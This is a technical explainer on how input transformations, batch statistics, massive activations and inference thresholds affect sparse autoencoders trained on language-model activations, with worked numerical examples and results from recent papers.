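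The Gemma experiment used k = 40, far below the L0 of 200 or more that *Sparse but Wrong* later estimated for the same layer. The low L0 may therefore have caused feature mixing in all the versions tested, and the best weights could be different at a higher L0.

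## Input scaling, batch normalisation and very large activations

Researchers usually transform a language model's activation vectors before feeding them into a sparse autoencoder. The transformation affects how strongly a sparsity penalty acts and which directions contribute most to the reconstruction error. It can also make one input's vector depend on the others in its batch. The choice of transformation matters most when a few tokens have vectors many times as long as the rest, as happens in many language models.

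### Ways of transforming the inputs

Let μ be the mean of the input vectors and C a constant. The common transformations use different amounts of information from other inputs:

| Transformation | New value | What it uses from other inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling by one constant | x / C | One number for the whole dataset |
| Centring | x − μ | The mean vector |
| Normalising to unit length | x / ‖x‖ | Nothing |
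| Standardising | Each coordinate minus its mean, divided by its standard deviation | Two numbers per coordinate |
| Whitening | Each principal component in units of its own standard deviation | The mean, all variances and all correlations |
| Batch normalisation | Each value minus its batch mean, divided by its batch standard deviation | The current batch |

Multiplying every vector by the same positive constant preserves their angles and relative lengths. Centring subtracts the mean vector, which removes what the inputs have in common. Normalising to unit length discards each vector's length, so (3, 4) and (30, 40) both become (0.6, 0.8), and recovering the original vector requires storing its length separately. Standardising gives every coordinate the same variance, and whitening also removes the correlations between coordinates.

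Input standardisation can use means and variances from a fixed sample or from each batch. *CADENCE* (2026), which trains BatchTopK autoencoders on a model of heart recordings, estimates the mean and scale of each coordinate once, from a random sample of tokens. An input therefore has the same standardised vector in every batch.

### The same L1 coefficient on smaller inputs

An L1 penalty with λ = 4 lowers every activation by 2, so a feature of strength 10 loses 20%. If we divide all inputs by 4, the strength becomes 2.5 and the activation 0.5, so the same coefficient removes 80%. Dividing by 5 or more reduces the activation to zero.

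If the inputs are divided by C, the coefficient λ of an L1 penalty must also be divided by C to get the original result. For an L0 penalty, the cut-off is √λ, so λ must be divided by C². TopK has no penalty coefficient to adjust, and its ranking stays the same when all inputs shrink by the same factor.

BatchTopK is also unaffected when all inputs are scaled by a single constant. Normalising each input to unit length does affect it, because very long vectors then no longer take a disproportionate share of the activations allowed per batch.

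Coefficients from different models are therefore hard to compare. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) tuned L1 autoencoders on eight language models toward an L0 of 64, after centring the vectors but not rescaling them. They needed a coefficient of 0.73 for Llama-3.1-8B and 11.9 for Gemma-2-9B. The two models differ in more than scale, but a coefficient copied from one to the other would have given a very different L0.

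### Batch normalisation

Batch normalisation is a common layer in neural networks, especially those for images. If an autoencoder applied it to pre-activations, latent i's value on an input would become

$$y_i = \gamma_i \, \frac{z_i - \mu_i}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2 + \epsilon}} + \beta_i$$

Here μᵢ and σᵢ² are the mean and variance of the latent's pre-activations across the current batch, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The scale γᵢ and the shift βᵢ are learned parameters.

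With γᵢ = 1, βᵢ = 0 and ε ignored, batch normalisation changes a pre-activation of 4 to (4 − 1)/1 = 3 in a batch with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. In a batch with mean 3 and standard deviation 2, it changes the same value to (4 − 3)/2 = 0.5. A latent with a threshold of 1 would fire in the first batch but not the second, although the input is identical. BatchTopK, as Bussmann and colleagues define it, keeps each surviving value unchanged, whereas batch normalisation can change every value.

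During training, the layer also keeps running averages of the batch means and variances:

$$\mu_i^{\text{run}} \leftarrow (1 - \rho)\,\mu_i^{\text{run}} + \rho\,\mu_i$$

with ρ often around 0.1, and likewise for the variance. At test time it uses these averages in place of the batch's own statistics. If they have settled at a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5, the pre-activation of 4 becomes 1.33 in every batch. Activations therefore depend on the batch in training but not at test time, provided that the user has switched the layer to its test mode. In training mode, a batch of one input gives a useless result, because each pre-activation equals its own mean and the output is βᵢ for any input.

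If a ReLU followed this layer, the layer would also partly control how often each latent fires. With γᵢ = 1 and βᵢ = −2, a latent fires when its pre-activation is more than two standard deviations above the batch mean. If the pre-activations are normally distributed, this happens on about 2.3% of inputs, regardless of their scale.

A single extreme input can distort batch normalisation. Suppose a latent's pre-activations in a batch of 4,096 have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, except for one value of 1,000. That value raises the standard deviation to about 16, so normalisation shrinks a pre-activation of 4 to 0.24.

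### Batch statistics in published autoencoders

Some published autoencoders use batch statistics, mostly on their inputs or in their loss. Park, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images*, trained Gated autoencoders on an image network. The network had learned from more than 100,000 pictures of neurons grown from the cells of healthy people and people with Parkinson's disease. Each input was a vector from one location in an image. The researchers describe these vectors as "batch-centered" and then normalised to unit length.

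If this means subtracting each training batch's own mean, the batch can change an input's direction as well as its length. For example, the vector (3, 4) normalises to (0.6, 0.8) when the batch mean is zero. When the batch mean is (3, 0), centring gives (0, 4), which normalises to (0, 1).

Park and colleagues normalised length because an image with more cells produces longer vectors, so length partly reflects cell density instead of the cells' condition. Normalising the image network's vectors generally improved predictions of how many cells had died. They still weighted the autoencoder's loss by the original lengths, to preserve information about which locations mattered. Their evidence concerns length and doesn't isolate the effect of batch centring.

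*Target Concept Tuning Improves Extreme Weather Forecasting* (2026) comes closer to batch normalisation. It standardises the inputs to a TopK autoencoder using the mean and standard deviation over all positions on one weather map. Each position's vector therefore depends on the whole map, and a latent responds to how unusual a position is compared with the rest of the map. But encoding the map again gives the same activations, because the other positions always come from that map, whereas the other tokens in a shuffled batch are random.

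A batch statistic can also affect training only through the loss. A TopK loss in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) divides each input's squared error by the input's squared distance from the batch mean. A squared error of 1 counts as 0.25 for an input at a squared distance of 4, and as 0.01 for one at 100. The batch mean affects how much each input contributes to training but never changes an activation directly.

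These papers describe such steps as part of their set-up. There is little controlled evidence on how batch normalisation or batch centring changes the latents an autoencoder learns, so the effects worked out above follow from the formulas, not from experiments.

### Whitening: theory and benchmark results

The evidence on whitening is better. Sarawatula and Klindt (2026), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, estimated a mean and covariance matrix from 20,480 vectors for one language model and 32,768 for another, and kept them fixed. The transformation is

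$$y = D^{-1/2} E^{\top} (x - \mu)$$

The columns of E are the principal components, and D is a diagonal matrix of the variances along them. A value of 10 along a component with standard deviation 10 becomes 1, while 0.5 along a component with standard deviation 0.1 becomes 5.

Their theoretical argument uses synthetic data with two features in two dimensions. They tried about a million pairs of candidate directions and measured how sparse the activations were and how well the directions matched the true ones. The pairs with the sparsest activations were the most accurate only after the data was whitened.

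This happens because whitening makes the directions of two uncorrelated features perpendicular if they have equal variance, which removes the interference between them. But in superposition there are too many features for all of them to be perpendicular. Sarawatula and Klindt offer the simulation as intuition and leave the analysis of realistic, high-dimensional data to future work.

They then trained ReLU and TopK autoencoders on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, with and without whitening, and averaged the results over widths and sparsity levels:

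| Measure (higher is better) | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | TopK | TopK, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Language model performance preserved | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.990 | 0.968 |
| Probing with one latent | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| Removing spurious correlations | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| Targeted Probe Perturbation | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |

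Whitening worsened reconstruction in both ReLU and TopK autoencoders but improved detection of a concept from a single latent by about 5 percentage points. The last two measures improved significantly only for ReLU. Sarawatula and Klindt report a 372% gain in Targeted Probe Perturbation, but the starting value was tiny, and the whitened ReLU autoencoders still scored below TopK without whitening. Chanin later advised against using Targeted Probe Perturbation.

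Some of the ReLU gains may come from a change in L0. The ReLU runs used the same three L1 coefficients with and without whitening, and the penalty was computed on activations in the whitened space. Whitening changes the scale of those activations, so the same coefficient probably produced a different L0. TopK had the same L0 either way, so its better probing score is more convincing.

Sarawatula and Klindt suggest that whitening hurts reconstruction because it gives noisy directions as much importance as informative ones. For TopK, a more specific explanation is that the autoencoder ranks latents by their size in the whitened space, while the loss measures error in the original space. For example, an activation of 1 along a component with standard deviation 10 contributes 10 to the original vector, but it ranks below an activation of 5 along a component with standard deviation 0.1, which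 contributes only 0.5.

### Massive activations

In many language models, a few coordinates take extremely large values at a few token positions, often the first token of a text. Researchers call these values massive activations, where "activation" means a value inside the language model, not the activation of a sparse autoencoder's latent. They are linked to attention sinks, which are tokens that receive much of the model's attention regardless of their meaning.

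A few such tokens can account for nearly all the variance in a dataset. Suppose one token in 100 has an activation that is 1,000 larger along one direction, and the variance along all other directions adds up to 100. The variance along that direction is 0.01 × 0.99 × 1,000², or 9,900, which is 99% of the total, so it becomes the first principal component (PC1).

Delisle and Tan found that the first principal component (PC1) accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of most models they studied. This large share develops during training and appears partway through the network. In trained Pythia-160M, PC1 accounted for 5% of the variance in the vectors that enter the first layer, 59% after layer 2 and 93% after layer 3. In untrained copies, it accounted for at most 5% at every layer.

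Replacing the value of PC1 with its average on every token raised the next-token loss of Qwen-2.5-7B from 2.58 to 8.44. An autoencoder meant to replace the original vectors therefore can't simply leave PC1 out.

### Why TopK can rebuild PC1 in many ways

Suppose an input consists only of PC1 at strength a, so x = av, where v has length 1. One latent with direction v and activation a reconstructs it exactly. But so do two latents that lean away from v on opposite sides. For any direction u perpendicular to v, and any angle θ below 90°, let

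$$d_+ = \cos\theta \, v + \sin\theta \, u, \qquad d_- = \cos\theta \, v - \sin\theta \, u$$

If both activations are a/(2 cos θ), the u components cancel and the sum is av. With a = 100 and θ = 60°, each latent has an activation of 100 and contributes 50 along v. One also contributes 86.6 along u, and the other −86.6.

TopK limits only how many latents fire, so both solutions are equally good if k is at least 2. There are infinitely many others because θ and u are arbitrary. A training run with a different random initialisation may end up with another perpendicular direction, and then each of its two latents has a cosine similarity of only cos² 60°, or 0.25, with the latents in the original run.

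In practice, TopK autoencoders divide PC1 among many more than two latents. Delisle and Tan call these latents tiles and found between 38 and 106 in each model. The number of tiles seems to depend more on k than on the total number of latents. In GPT-2, the median was 35 tiles at k = 32 and 65 at k = 64, and it was 64 with twice as many latents. On tokens with massive activations, about 63 of the 64 active latents pointed at least partly along PC1. TopK must activate k latents even on these tokens, where one direction dominates.

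### The most important latents are the least reproducible

Many latents were already known to change from one run to the next. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared runs on Llama-3-8B that differed only in their random starting points. Delisle and Tan cite their finding that the runs shared only 30% of latents, and that ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty shared more than TopK autoencoders at similar sparsity.

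Delisle and Tan tested on ten models whether the latents that matter most to the language model are an exception, since one might expect the data to determine them more firmly. They trained TopK autoencoders with k = 64 and four times as many latents as dimensions, on 5 million tokens from Wikipedia articles. They measured a latent's importance by setting its activation to zero and recording how much the language model's loss rose. They counted a latent as shared if another run contained a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own.

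In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. Across the five most affected models, 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 had no match. In Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, where PC1's share of the variance is smaller, the important latents were more reproducible than average.

The problem is limited to the very top of the ranking. Among GPT-2's 300 most important latents, 60% were shared, compared with 47% for the whole dictionary. But researchers often choose latents to study only from the top of such a list.

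The geometry of the tiles also explains why they rank so high. In the example with two latents, removing both loses PC1 and gives a squared error of a², or 10,000. Removing only one leaves the other's u component with nothing to cancel it, for a squared error of

$$\frac{a^2}{4\cos^2\theta}$$

At 60° this is also 10,000, but at 80° it is about 83,000. A latent can therefore look very important because removing it disturbs a cancellation, even if the u component is unrelated to the input.

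Delisle and Tan checked this by removing only the part of each top latent's contribution that is perpendicular to PC1. In GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and two Pythia models, this did 88% to 100% as much damage as removing the whole latent, even though PC1 was still fully reconstructed.

Part of the effect depends on replacing activations with zero. When the researchers instead replaced a latent's nonzero activations with other nonzero values it takes, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 were shared without any change to the autoencoder, but in Pythia-1.4B the figure was still only 27.5%.

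### What different sparsity rules do with PC1

The L1 penalty that causes shrinkage also breaks the tie between solutions, because it favours the one with the smallest total activation. The latent that points along PC1 reconstructs it with a total activation of 100, while the two latents at 60° need 200. In general, the total activation is at least the length of the reconstructed vector, and equals it only if every active latent points in the same direction as that vector.

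Delisle and Tan compared the designs directly. The table gives the percentage of the 50 most important latents that another run shared:

| Model | PC1's share of variance | TopK | BatchTopK | JumpReLU | Gated | ReLU with L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 6 | 33 | 32 | 47 | 97 |
| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 5.5 | 17.5 | 11.5 | 11 | 100 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.4% | 10 | 14 | 12 | 86 | 98.5 |
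| Gemma-2-9B | 70.0% | 90 | 90 | 75 | 63 | 95 |

The JumpReLU autoencoders here set their thresholds from the data and recalibrated them periodically, instead of learning them by gradient descent.

The Gated results vary because this design penalises the gate values rather than the final activations. On Pythia-6.9B, raising the gate penalty from 7 to 8 increased sharing from 15% to 77%. On GPT-2, adding a penalty on the final activations raised sharing from 11% to 98%. With a weaker version of that penalty, sharing was 89% when the penalty adjusted only the scale and bias used to estimate size, but 10% when it adjusted only the shared encoder directions.

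An L1 term can also help TopK without much shrinkage. When Delisle and Tan added one with a coefficient of 0.3 on GPT-2, sharing among the top 50 rose from 6.4% to 94.9%. Mean L0 fell only from 64.00 to 63.47, and reconstruction outside PC1 improved very slightly.

However, with the penalty, the number of latents partly aligned with PC1 rose from 65 to about 1,300, rather than the tiles simply being replaced by one latent along PC1. Of these latents, 72% were shared, up from 3%, and they still made up most of the top 50. So the penalty makes the solution reproducible, but the two-latent example doesn't fully describe it.

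Results are also sensitive to the coefficient's value. In another GPT-2 experiment with somewhat different training settings, the same value of 0.3 made the dictionary collapse, leaving 53 live latents and a mean L0 of 0.05. On Pythia-1.4B, values from 0.1 to 1 worked well, but a value of 10 lowered L0 to about 8 and more than doubled the error outside PC1.

### How PC1 inflates variance explained

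Massive activations also distort the usual measure of reconstruction. Let w₁ be PC1's share of the variance. The squared error is the sum of the error along PC1 and the error in all other directions, and the variance divides in the same way, so

$$\mathrm{FVU} = w_1 \, \mathrm{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1 - w_1)\, \mathrm{FVU}_{\text{rest}}$$

Autoencoders reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly. In Delisle and Tan's measurements, it accounted for less than 0.3% of the total error. Leaving out that term gives

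$$\frac{\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{rest}}}{\mathrm{FVU}} \approx \frac{1}{1 - w_1}$$

If the first principal component accounts for 90% of the variance, the reported fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) understates the error in the other components by a factor of 10. At 99%, the factor is 100.

| Model | PC1's share of variance | Reported FVU | FVU outside PC1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.89% | 0.04% | 33.0% | 892 |
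| GPT-2 | 96.85% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 32 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.7% | 21.7% | 3.3 |

The Qwen autoencoders explain 99.96% of the variance, but reconstructing PC1 alone would explain 99.89%. They miss a third of the variance outside PC1. The Gemma autoencoders' reported FVU is about 180 times as high, although they reconstruct all the other directions, taken together, better than the Qwen ones do.

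The data can affect PC1's share of the variance as much as the model does. Delisle and Tan evaluated a published Pythia-160M autoencoder on texts of different lengths. PC1's share was 88% for texts of 128 tokens, 67% for 512 and 33% for 2,049, probably because longer texts contain proportionally fewer first tokens. The reported FVU rose from 0.024 to 0.119, which makes the autoencoder look five times worse on long texts, but FVU outside PC1 stayed between 0.18 and 0.19.

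Among other published autoencoders, the median ratio was 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2 and at most 1.05 for the original Gemma Scope and for OpenAI's GPT-2 autoencoders. OpenAI trained its autoencoders on vectors centred and normalised to unit length. For one of them, the ratio was 1.03 in that normalised space but 10.9 in the original space.

### Removing PC1 before training

Delisle and Tan's main remedy is to remove the first principal component (PC1) from the autoencoder's input. They find PC1 from the centred training vectors, subtract each vector's projection onto it, and train the autoencoder on what remains. They then add the original projection back to the reconstruction, so the language model still receives it.

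In the affected models, sharing among the top 50 rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Error outside PC1 fell in every model, by 33.9% for Qwen-2.5-7B and by less than 5% for the others. The damage to Qwen's predictions also fell, by 44%.

This comparison slightly favours the new method, which passes on PC1's value in addition to the 64 active latents. With k reduced to 63 to compensate, Qwen kept 99.4% of its improvement in reconstruction, and three other models kept 68% to 80%.

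For an existing autoencoder, it is enough to exclude latents that point partly along PC1 from the importance ranking. This removed at most 4% of live latents, and 77.5% to 96% of the new top 50 were shared. In GPT-2, ignoring the first token of each text when measuring importance raised sharing from 5.5% to 70%.

Starting one latent along PC1 under ordinary TopK training also helped, raising sharing in GPT-2 to 68%. But it increased the error outside PC1 from 0.149 to 0.165.

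The newly selected latents also seem more useful. Delisle and Tan edited five latents at a time to change whether a model preferred "is" or "are" after a sentence's subject. In Pythia-1.4B, these edits never worked with latents from the original top 50, but worked 37.5% of the time with latents selected after removing PC1. The gains were smaller in GPT-2 (7.1%) and Qwen (2.0%). In Gemma-2-2B, the edits worked about 64% of the time whether or not they removed PC1.

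### Normalisation, filtering and whitening compared

Other transformations might solve the same problem. Scaling by one constant can't, because it leaves PC1's share of the variance unchanged. Delisle and Tan tested several alternatives, reversed each transformation after reconstruction, and measured the FVU outside PC1:

| Method | GPT-2 | Pythia-1.4B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
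| Centring only | 0.137 | 0.221 | 0.323 | 0.198 |
| Removing PC1, k = 63 | 0.134 | 0.219 | 0.202 | 0.195 |
| Normalising each vector | 0.138 | 0.222 | 0.474 | 0.195 |
| Leaving out very long vectors in training | 76.9 | 1.85 | 253 | 24.3 |
| Whitening | 0.134 | 0.218 | 0.196 | 0.200 |

Normalising made little difference except on Qwen, where it increased the error by almost half. One reason may be that restoring the original lengths magnifies errors on the longest vectors. An error of 0.05 on a vector of length 1 becomes an error of 500 if the original length was 10,000.

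Filtering removed vectors more than ten times the median length from the training data. On such vectors, the resulting autoencoders made far larger errors than they would have by returning the mean. On ordinary tokens, they did slightly better than the standard version in three models and clearly worse in Qwen. Filtering is therefore workable only if users also exclude the very long vectors when they use the autoencoder. Qwen Scope, a published set of autoencoders for Qwen models, used such a filter. At one layer, its fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) was 1.02 on all tokens, but 0.24 after Delisle and Tan removed the longest 0.8% of vectors.

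Whitening did about as well as removing PC1, and in Qwen it may have worked for much the same reason. To avoid dividing by tiny numbers, the researchers added 0.01% of PC1's variance to the variance of every component. Qwen's other components have, on average, far less variance than this added amount, so whitening mostly shrinks PC1 and multiplies the rest by nearly the same number.

Whitening also increased the total error in all four models, by a factor of 2.4 in Qwen, but reduced the error outside PC1 in three of them. A drop in variance explained, like the one Sarawatula and Klindt measured, can therefore come from slightly worse reconstruction of PC1 while the rest of the reconstruction improves. That probably doesn't explain their result on Gemma-2-2B, because whitening slightly increased the error outside PC1 for that model in Delisle and Tan's test.

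This comparison covers only reconstruction. It doesn't establish whether normalising or whitening would make the most important latents recur from run to run.

### Where removing PC1 doesn't help

The proof that PC1 has many exact reconstructions applies only to an input consisting entirely of PC1. Real inputs contain other components, and the effect depends on how strongly PC1 dominates. At the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, where PC1 accounts for only 11% of the variance, 96% of the top 50 latents were already shared, and removing PC1 didn't increase that percentage.

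Leaving out first tokens is a simpler fix, but it works only for some models. It lowered PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 4% in GPT-2 and from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen-2.5-7B, PC1 still accounted for 99.7%.

Massive activations also don't explain why most latents fail to recur. Removing PC1 changed which latents ranked as important, but sharing across the whole dictionary stayed between 44% and 68%. It fell slightly in GPT-2, from 46.6% to 44.3%.

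In the image model DINOv2, removing PC1 lowered sharing across the whole dictionary from 29% to 17% and improved reconstruction outside PC1 by only 3%. The test used BatchTopK autoencoders trained on a small set of images, so the result may not hold for other image models.

Removing PC1 also had mixed effects on interpretability. In Delisle and Tan's automated test, it raised the scores of the most important latents for GPT-2, Qwen and three Pythia models, but lowered them for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. When they used 20 latents to classify texts by topic or sentiment, removing PC1 changed average accuracy by less than one percentage point in every model.

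## Reading the activations of one input

Researchers mostly use a trained sparse autoencoder on single texts. They record which latents fire on a word and how strongly, then try to work out what the language model represents there. With TopK or JumpReLU, these activations depend only on that word's vector. A BatchTopK autoencoder can give the same vector different activations in different batches, because its training rule limits the total number of active latents across the batch.

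### The same input in different batches

Input B from the first section has pre-activations of 4, 3, 2 and 0.5. With k = 2, a batch of three inputs has six places. Suppose we replace input A with a quiet input, whose pre-activations are 1.5, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, or with a loud one, whose pre-activations are 50, 40, 30 and 20:

| Batch | Values that survive | Activations of B |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 9, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3 | 4, 3, 0, 0 |
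| Quiet input, B, C | 6, 4, 3, 2.5, 2, 1.5 | 4, 3, 2, 0 |
| Loud input, B, C | 50, 40, 30, 20, 6, 4 | 4, 0, 0, 0 |
| B alone | 4, 3 | 4, 3, 0, 0 |

B's text, vector and pre-activations are the same in every row. When B is batched with the quiet input, its third latent goes from 0 to 2. The loud input takes four of the six places in its batch, so B's second latent drops to 0. If the decoder directions are perpendicular and the pre-activations are the true strengths, B's squared error is 4.25 in the original batch, 0.25 with the quiet input and 13.25 with the loud one.

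Latent 1 has a value of 4 in every batch, because the batch affects which activations are kept but not their size. The strongest activations are therefore fairly reliable, while those near the cut-off can be kept in one batch and set to zero in another. One researcher could find latent 3 inactive on B and conclude that its feature is absent, while another, using the same autoencoder and text but a different batch, finds it active at 2.

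Encoding each token separately makes the results repeatable, but BatchTopK on a batch of one is the same as TopK. When encoded alone, C keeps its activation of 2.5, which is dropped in the original batch, and the quiet input keeps 1.5 and 0.9. In the swap test on GPT-2, an autoencoder trained with BatchTopK performed poorly under TopK, so encoding tokens separately is a bad way to remove the dependence on the batch.

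### Why one prompt is an unusual batch

Encoding a whole prompt at once isn't a good solution either, because its tokens are much more alike than those in a shuffled training batch. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* reports that in Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, after a latent fires, the vectors of later tokens point further along its decoder direction than average. This excess shrinks with distance roughly as a power law, with an exponent of about 0.32 in natural documents and about 0.9 in texts assembled from sentences of different documents. The excess after 64 tokens is therefore about 26% of its size after one token in natural documents, but only about 2% in the assembled texts. Shuffling individual tokens, as in a training batch, also removes the continuity within sentences.

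The ranking can also make a token's BatchTopK activations depend on later text, even though the token's vector does not change in most language models, which process text from left to right. Suppose a prompt has 50 tokens and k = 32, so BatchTopK keeps 1,600 pre-activations. A user then adds 50 tokens that have an average of 45 pre-activations each above the old cut-off. BatchTopK now keeps 3,200 pre-activations, but 3,850 exceed the old cut-off. The cut-off must rise to remove 650 of them, and some of those will probably be on the original 50 tokens.

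Adding a paragraph to the end of a prompt could therefore change the plot of a latent's activity, even on the words before that paragraph. Padding tokens, which fill out shorter texts so that all texts in a batch have equal length, can have a similar effect unless the user removes them before the ranking.

### The inference threshold

Bussmann and colleagues remove the dependence by replacing the ranking with a fixed cut-off once training is over. To find this inference threshold, they run the training rule on a number of batches, take the smallest activation that survives in each, and average these values:

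$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{\text{batches}}\Big[\min\{\, f_i(x_j) : f_i(x_j) > 0 \,\}\Big]$$

In the three batches of three inputs above, the smallest surviving values are 3, 1.5 and 4, so the threshold is their average, about 2.83. The autoencoder then keeps every pre-activation above 2.83 unchanged and sets the rest to zero. This is the JumpReLU function with one threshold shared by all latents, set by averaging instead of gradient descent.

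| Input | Activations with a threshold of 2.83 | L0 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 7, 5, 0 | 3 |
| B | 4, 3, 0, 0 | 2 |
| C | 6, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Quiet input | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Loud input | 50, 40, 30, 20 | 4 |

B now has the same activations in every batch. No features fire on the quiet input, so the autoencoder reconstructs it as the shared offset b.

The threshold approximates a quantile of the pre-activations. With k = 32 and 12,288 latents, BatchTopK keeps the top 0.26% of all pre-activations, so the threshold should lie near the lowest value in that group. But the threshold is an average of the batches' cut-offs, which can differ from the quantile of all the data together. In the three example batches, which contain nine inputs, BatchTopK with k = 2 keeps 18 entries in total. The 18th largest value across the batches is 2.5, whereas the average cut-off is 2.83. Only 16 entries exceed 2.83,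 which gives a mean L0 of 1.78 instead of 2. With thousands of shuffled tokens per batch, the cut-offs hardly vary, so their average should nearly equal the quantile.

In the researchers' own test on GPT-2 Small, the fixed threshold slightly improved reconstruction. They argue that this is because the batch ranking acts as a noisier version of the same threshold. The case of perpendicular directions supports this explanation, because a single threshold then keeps the largest entries across all batches, which gives the lowest error for a given total number of active latents. The ranking keeps the same number of entries in every batch, even when one batch needs fewer than another.

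### Thresholds measured on two versions of GPT-2

*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) used the same method and published the values. It compares two versions of GPT-2 Small. One had extra training on ordinary text, and the other had adversarial training, in which small disturbances to the token vectors make the text harder to predict. Elimadi trained three BatchTopK autoencoders on each version, each with 12,288 latents and k = 32, and averaged the smallest surviving activation over held-out batches.

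With random seed 42, the threshold was 0.785 for the standard model and 0.741 for the adversarially trained one. The other two seeds gave 0.783 and 0.787 for the standard model, and 0.742 and 0.743 for the adversarially trained one. The gap between the models is about ten times the largest difference between seeds. A threshold is therefore specific to one pair of language model and autoencoder, and users should not copy it to another pair, even when both autoencoders have the same design and the same k.

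The fixed threshold also gave a lower reconstruction error than batch selection in all six autoencoders, by 0.6% to 0.7% for the standard model and about 0.3% for the adversarially trained one. This gain is small enough that it could come from the threshold letting slightly more latents fire, so a fair comparison needs the mean L0 under both rules.

The study counts active latents, so Elimadi wanted to prevent one prompt's activations from depending on the other prompts in the batch. On sentences that the model has to complete with the right person's name, 1,612 latents fired at the relevant positions in the standard model and 1,196 in the adversarially trained one. The standard model had the higher count for all three seeds. However, the thresholds come from varied web text, while the test sentences follow a few templates. If the templates raise pre-activations more in one model than in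 the other, the choice of thresholds could explain part of the difference in counts. Repeating the count with both thresholds slightly higher and slightly lower would test this.

### Running averages and separate thresholds

Many researchers estimate the threshold during training, which saves a separate pass over the data. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* describes an estimate that starts at step 1,000 and has a decay of 0.999. The usual form of such an update is

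$$\theta \leftarrow 0.999\,\theta + 0.001\,\theta_{\text{batch}}$$

where θ with the subscript "batch" is the smallest surviving activation in the current batch. Batch normalisation keeps its running averages in the same way. With this decay, about 95% of the weight falls on the most recent 3,000 steps, or roughly 1% of that paper's 244,140 training steps. The estimate therefore reflects the nearly finished encoder, although small changes during those last steps make it slightly out of date.

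Open-source training code has spread the practice beyond language models. Yu and Olson (2026), in *VFUSE*, used the dictionary_learning library to train autoencoders on models that design and fold proteins. For inference, they replaced the batch cut-off with a single learned threshold, so an input's activations no longer depend on the rest of the batch. They trained with k = 80 and report a mean L0 of 79.9 on held-out data. Batch selection would normally give exactly 80, so the figure probably comes from the fixed threshold. If so, such a threshold can closely reproduce the intended sparsity on data similar to the training data.

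Levinson gave every latent its own threshold instead of using BatchTopK, because the *MetaSAEs* experiments measured how often pairs of latents fire on the same token. Under BatchTopK, that frequency depends on which other tokens are in the batch. A batch with many strong activations can also remove many weak ones at once, so weak latents appear and disappear together even if their features are unrelated.

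For each latent, Levinson used 5 million tokens to find the threshold at which the latent fires about as often as it does under BatchTopK. The example shows how this differs from a single threshold. The three batches contain nine inputs, counting B and C once for each batch:

| Latent | Times it fires under BatchTopK | Best-matching threshold | Times it fires with that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
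| 1 | 9 | Below 1.5 | 9 |
| 2 | 5 | Between 2.5 and 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | Between 2 and 5 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | Between 1 and 20 | 1 |

Latent 1 now fires on the quiet input at 1.5, which a shared threshold of 2.83 would set to zero. Latent 3 can't match its original count because it fired on B in only one of the three batches, and a fixed threshold gives the same result for every copy of B.

If the cut-off were the same in every batch, a shared threshold at that value would reproduce every latent's frequency, and separate thresholds would add nothing. Separate thresholds matter more when the cut-off varies between batches, but they take more data to estimate, especially for rare latents. In Levinson's autoencoder, with 20,480 latents and k = 64, the average latent fires about 15,600 times in 5 million tokens, but a latent that fires on one token in a million fires only about five times, too few to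 estimate its threshold precisely.

### A threshold keeps the context of its calibration data

A fixed threshold removes the influence of the current batch, but it still depends on the batches used to set it. In the example, calibrating only on the batch with the quiet input would give a threshold of 1.5, and B would have three active latents. Calibrating only on the batch with the loud input would give a threshold of 4, and B would have one active latent if the rule keeps values equal to the threshold, or none if it requires values above it. B's activations would be repeatable in each case. Calibrating on program code and then reading novels can cause the same kind of error, which could not be detected from the activations alone.

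Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, give a formula for one way this happens. Take a value that follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and suppose it counts as active when its absolute size exceeds τ. Its firing rate is

$$p = 2\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\tau}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. With τ = 2, quadrupling the variance from 1 to 4 raises the firing rate from 4.6% to 31.7%. A latent that fires only on positive values would go from 2.3% to 15.9%. The threshold hasn't moved, and neither has the direction to which the latent responds.

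Latents that fire rarely are even more sensitive, because their thresholds lie further out in the tail. Suppose the pre-activations of all 12,288 latents are normally distributed and the threshold keeps the top 0.26%, for a mean L0 of 32. A 10% increase in the standard deviation would raise L0 to about 68, and doubling the standard deviation would raise it to about 1,000. Real pre-activations probably have heavier tails than a normal distribution, which would make the effect smaller. Scaling every vector to the same length, as Elimadi did, also protects against an overall change in scale, but not against a change in the vectors' typical directions.

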